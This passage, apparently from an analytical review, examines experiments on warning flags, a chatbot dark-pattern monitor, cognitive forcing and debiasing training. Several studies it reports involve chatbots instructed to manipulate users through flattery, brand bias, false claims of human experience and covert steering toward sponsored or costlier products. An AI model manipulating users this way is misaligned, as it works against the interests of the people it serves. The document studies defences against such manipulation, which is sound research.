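The evidence that training helps one kind of flag and not the other is weaker than it looks. The explanation added 0.27 to the effect of the "fake" text and 0.09 to that of the stop sign. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.10 for each figure and about 0.15 for the difference between them, so the difference of 0.18 could easily be chance. The explanation did help the combined flag more than the stop sign alone, by a little over two standard errors, but the combined flag also includes a stop sign, so this comparison doesn't test the text on its own.

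Like Facebook's own flag, the stop-sign flag included the word "Disputed". The explanation had made Facebook's flag much more effective, so on the two-system account it should have improved the stop-sign flag too. Moravec and colleagues suggest that the stop sign's strong effect made the gain harder to detect. However, once people had read the explanation, the stop-sign flag worked no better than Facebook's.

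A single process could produce much the same results. In Kruglanski's unimodel, a flag is evidence like any other. "Declared fake" is a stronger claim than "disputed", and a stop sign suggests more danger than a caution sign, so a flag that combines "Declared fake" with a stop sign leaves little doubt about its meaning. An explanation should then help most when the flag is vague, as Facebook's was. This account has a gap too, because the explanation still helped when the flag said "Declared fake", which is hardly vague. Perhaps people also wanted a reason to trust the fact-checkers.

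Participants in the main experiment had no deadline or memory task, and Moravec and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred how participants were thinking from the ratings they gave. Adding a memory task would test the theory more directly. If the theory is right, the distraction should weaken the effect of the text but not the effect of the stop sign.

The explanation always came before the last four headlines, so people might have grown more sceptical as they went along. To check, Moravec and colleagues tested another 84 people, randomly choosing some to get the explanation before they saw any headlines. The explanation made Facebook's flag more effective and had no reliable effect on belief in headlines without a flag, so it did not just make people suspicious. The researchers did not repeat this check with the stop sign.

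These results are encouraging for Vigil because they show that a small mark on a post can change what people believe. But the researchers assigned the flags to headlines at random, so the flags lowered belief whether or not a headline warranted one. A stronger flag does more harm when the software marks an innocent passage, as language models often did in Fettach and De Bie's tests.

The flags also showed people the result of a fact-check, which Vigil's designers regard as help for the slow system. If a stop sign can convey that result at a glance, there is less reason to flag rhetoric before checking facts.

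### A barking dog in the chat window

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured how warnings affect people's decisions. Its software monitors a conversation with a chatbot for "dark patterns", tactics that steer users against their own interests. It looks for flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to have had human experiences, topics the user didn't ask about, and harmful advice. An animated dog beside the conversation barks when the software detects one.

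The 150 participants, all from the United States, used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern at ten points, each followed by a decision. At one point it praised a hotel at length as a boutique gem and described the alternative in one plain sentence, although the praised hotel cost more and had worse ratings.

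Participants were in five groups of 30. Two groups read about the five dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Two other groups had no briefing but got a warning whenever the dog barked. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before going on. Everyone could click a small flag on any message that seemed manipulative.

| Group | Followed the manipulative advice | Flagged the manipulative messages |
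|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly changed how often they followed the advice, reducing it by 18 points. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of the group given this warning. Yet participants rarely flagged the manipulation. Four in five flagged none of the ten messages, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much manipulation they later reported noticing.

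The dog barked only after the chatbot's message appeared, so many participants had probably started to read it. For a decision like choosing a hotel, a warning can evidently still work after the manipulation, as long as it comes before the choice. A delay of three or four seconds, like Vigil's, would matter less for such a decision than the designers' theory implies.

However, the compliance rate covers only the manipulative suggestions. People who heard the dog bark repeatedly may have become warier of all the chatbot's suggestions, including the good ones.

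### Whether asking for a reply made the warning worse

It is tempting to conclude that the required reply spoiled the warning, because the group that could dismiss it differed significantly from the unprotected group and the group that had to reply did not. But this inference compares each warning with no warning, and never compares the warnings with each other. The direct difference is 63.0 − 53.7 = 9.3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.194 after correction for multiple comparisons). With the published standard deviations, its standard error is:

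√(20.9²/30 + 19.0²/30) ≈ 5.2

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to 20 points. Requiring a reply may have removed most of the warning's effect, or it may have made no difference. The warning with a reply may also have worked, since the interval for its 8.7-point advantage over no protection runs from just below zero to about 18. The researchers would have needed about 75 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 9.3 points between the warnings.

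The result counts somewhat against Poonsiriwong and colleagues' prediction that the warning with a reply would protect people best. They suggest that a warning people can dismiss may work through fast processing, while writing a reply uses up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not measure attention, mental load or deliberation.

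Annoyance would also explain these figures. The detection results imply that each participant who got warnings saw about 13 in 28 exchanges, including around four at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. One group had to type something each time a warning appeared, but there was no minimum length, so a participant who wanted to move on could enter a single letter.

The other group's warning also gave people something to reflect on. It named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the message, which people could think about before they dismissed the warning. The participants who turned down the hotel may have been the ones who did so. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can work without forcing people to reflect, but not that it can work when they don't reflect.

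### Earlier experiments with cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means making people pause or write an answer before they go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Most experiments with AI have tested cognitive forcing on single decisions, with mixed results.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI system gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given cognitive forcing, which meant they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the advice. When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people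 followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48 percent of the time with cognitive forcing. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the rates were 30 and 26 percent, which was not a significant difference.

Forcing protected people only partly. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time with forcing and 8 percent without it, but people with no AI system did so 49 percent of the time. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). So people with forcing must have done slightly worse when the advice was right, at roughly 67 percent compared with 72. That difference is small enough to be chance, but some of the benefit of forcing may have come from people trusting the system less in general.

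The effect of making people think seems to depend on what they are asked to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though participants thought it was more helpful, and combining the two exercises had no clear further benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

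For the Mill Road post, this suggests asking what the expert's forecast assumes about how customers travel. Making a reader fill in a box before she can scroll on would only slow her down.

### Training people's first answers

A warning has to appear every time, whereas training could in principle change how people react when no tool is running. Franiatte and colleagues tested such training in the French experiment, where people gave a hurried first answer and then an unhurried second one. The 147 participants solved three kinds of problem, including ones like the bat and ball. Partway through, 70 of them read short explanations that gave the tempting answer and the right one, and showed without algebra why the tempting one was wrong. The others solved the same problems without explanations.

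| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, first answer | 37.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained, final answer | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| Untrained, first answer | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| Untrained, final answer | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Before the training, time to think raised accuracy by almost 14 points. Afterwards it added just over one point, because most people now got the answer right even when they had to respond quickly while remembering a pattern of dots. The training seemed to have given them a better intuition rather than taught them to correct a bad one, which is consistent with De Neys's account of correct intuitions.

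Accuracy stayed at about 90 percent on the control problems, where the tempting answer is correct. This rules out another explanation, that people had simply learned to reject whatever answer came to mind first. Trials of tools against manipulation need a similar check that mixes sound appeals to experts with unsound ones, but few have included one.

The effect can last at least two months. In *Boosting debiasing* (2024), Franiatte, De Neys and their colleagues trained 120 English speakers. A second session within a week helped nearly everyone, and the gains remained two months later. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) reported in a conference poster, also called *Boosting Debiasing*, that an animated video improved both first and final answers for at least two months.

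Other psychologists use similar training for the opposite purpose, to make people reflect. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a brief course in which people answer three trick questions, read explanations of the biases behind them, write down what they have learned and are then told to rely on reflection. The course raised scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Such training could work by making people think longer, by improving their first answers, or both, and only a test that records a hurried first answer can show which.

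### From arithmetic to rhetoric

None of these training experiments used persuasive messages. Bago and colleagues applied the two-response method to news headlines but did not train anyone. In *Can we train better medical intuition?*, Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026) consider extending the training to doctors, who also have to judge quickly. It is still unknown whether the training would help people resist loaded language or appeals to authority.

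Training people to judge appeals to authority may be harder than training them to solve bat-and-ball problems. Those problems share a structure, so participants could use the explanation of one to solve the next, and they were tested on problems much like the ones explained. An expert's name can support a good argument or a bad one, so readers would have to learn to look for the evidence beside it. Franiatte and colleagues also cite an experiment in which telling people only whether they were right or wrong did little for their accuracy. Readers may learn as little from a highlight labelled "appeal to authority" if it doesn't explain what would make the appeal a good one.

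An experiment could use pairs of short posts. In both posts of each pair, an expert predicts that a bus lane will ruin the shops, but only one post gives the results of a customer survey. Half of the participants would first read explanations of several such pairs. All participants would then rate each claim quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, and again at leisure. If the training improves intuition, it should lower the quick ratings of unsupported claims but not those of supported claims. If it lowers both, it has only taught people to distrust experts.

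### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

The warnings in AI Watchdog changed what people did but did not make them better at pointing out manipulation. People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, found that a chatbot could shift shoppers' choices without their noticing, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that even the participants who noticed often chose the promoted product.

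Labels may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had chatbots promote sponsored products to shoppers in two experiments with 2,012 people in total. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61 percent chose a sponsored product, and fewer than one in four realised it was steering them. Marking the products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. The researchers suspect people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. A highlight on the word "butcher" could fail in the same way if readers learn that the word is loaded but don't consider how it has affected their view of the bus lane.

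The measurements may explain part of the gap. Clicking a flag takes effort, and AI Watchdog participants had little reason to report a message again when the dog had just barked at it. Participants who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages (a correlation of 0.19) but were not reliably less likely to follow the advice (−0.07). With 150 people, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.09, so a modest protective effect remains possible.

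Following manipulative advice can also be sensible. People flagged claims to human experience more often than any other dark pattern, at 14 percent, yet they followed the advice 73 percent of the time. Someone may see that a chatbot cannot remember the smell of fresh bread in Paris and still want to visit the bakery. The hotels made a better test because people could look up the prices and ratings and see which hotel was worse.

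Some influence remains after people recognize it, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. A reader who knows that "spineless" is an insult may still think less of the council.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a monitor could change people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. They see this as a second layer of persuasion on top of the first, and a company with other aims could use the same monitor to sell hotels. They want independent auditors to examine such monitors, and they want the software to run on the user's own device so that nobody else can learn who is easiest to influence.

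To measure resistance to the Mill Road post, a researcher could give half the readers the shopkeeper's wording and the other half the same facts in plain words, then compare how many in each group sign the petition against the bus lane. Counting total signatures would not be enough, because some readers would have good reasons to sign. Suppose that 40 percent sign after the loaded version and 30 percent after the plain one. A tool that lowers the first figure to 30 percent and leaves the second unchanged has protected people from the rhetoric, even if none of them can say which word influenced them. If the tool lowers both figures by ten points, the wording has as much influence as before, and the tool has only made people less likely to sign whichever version they read.
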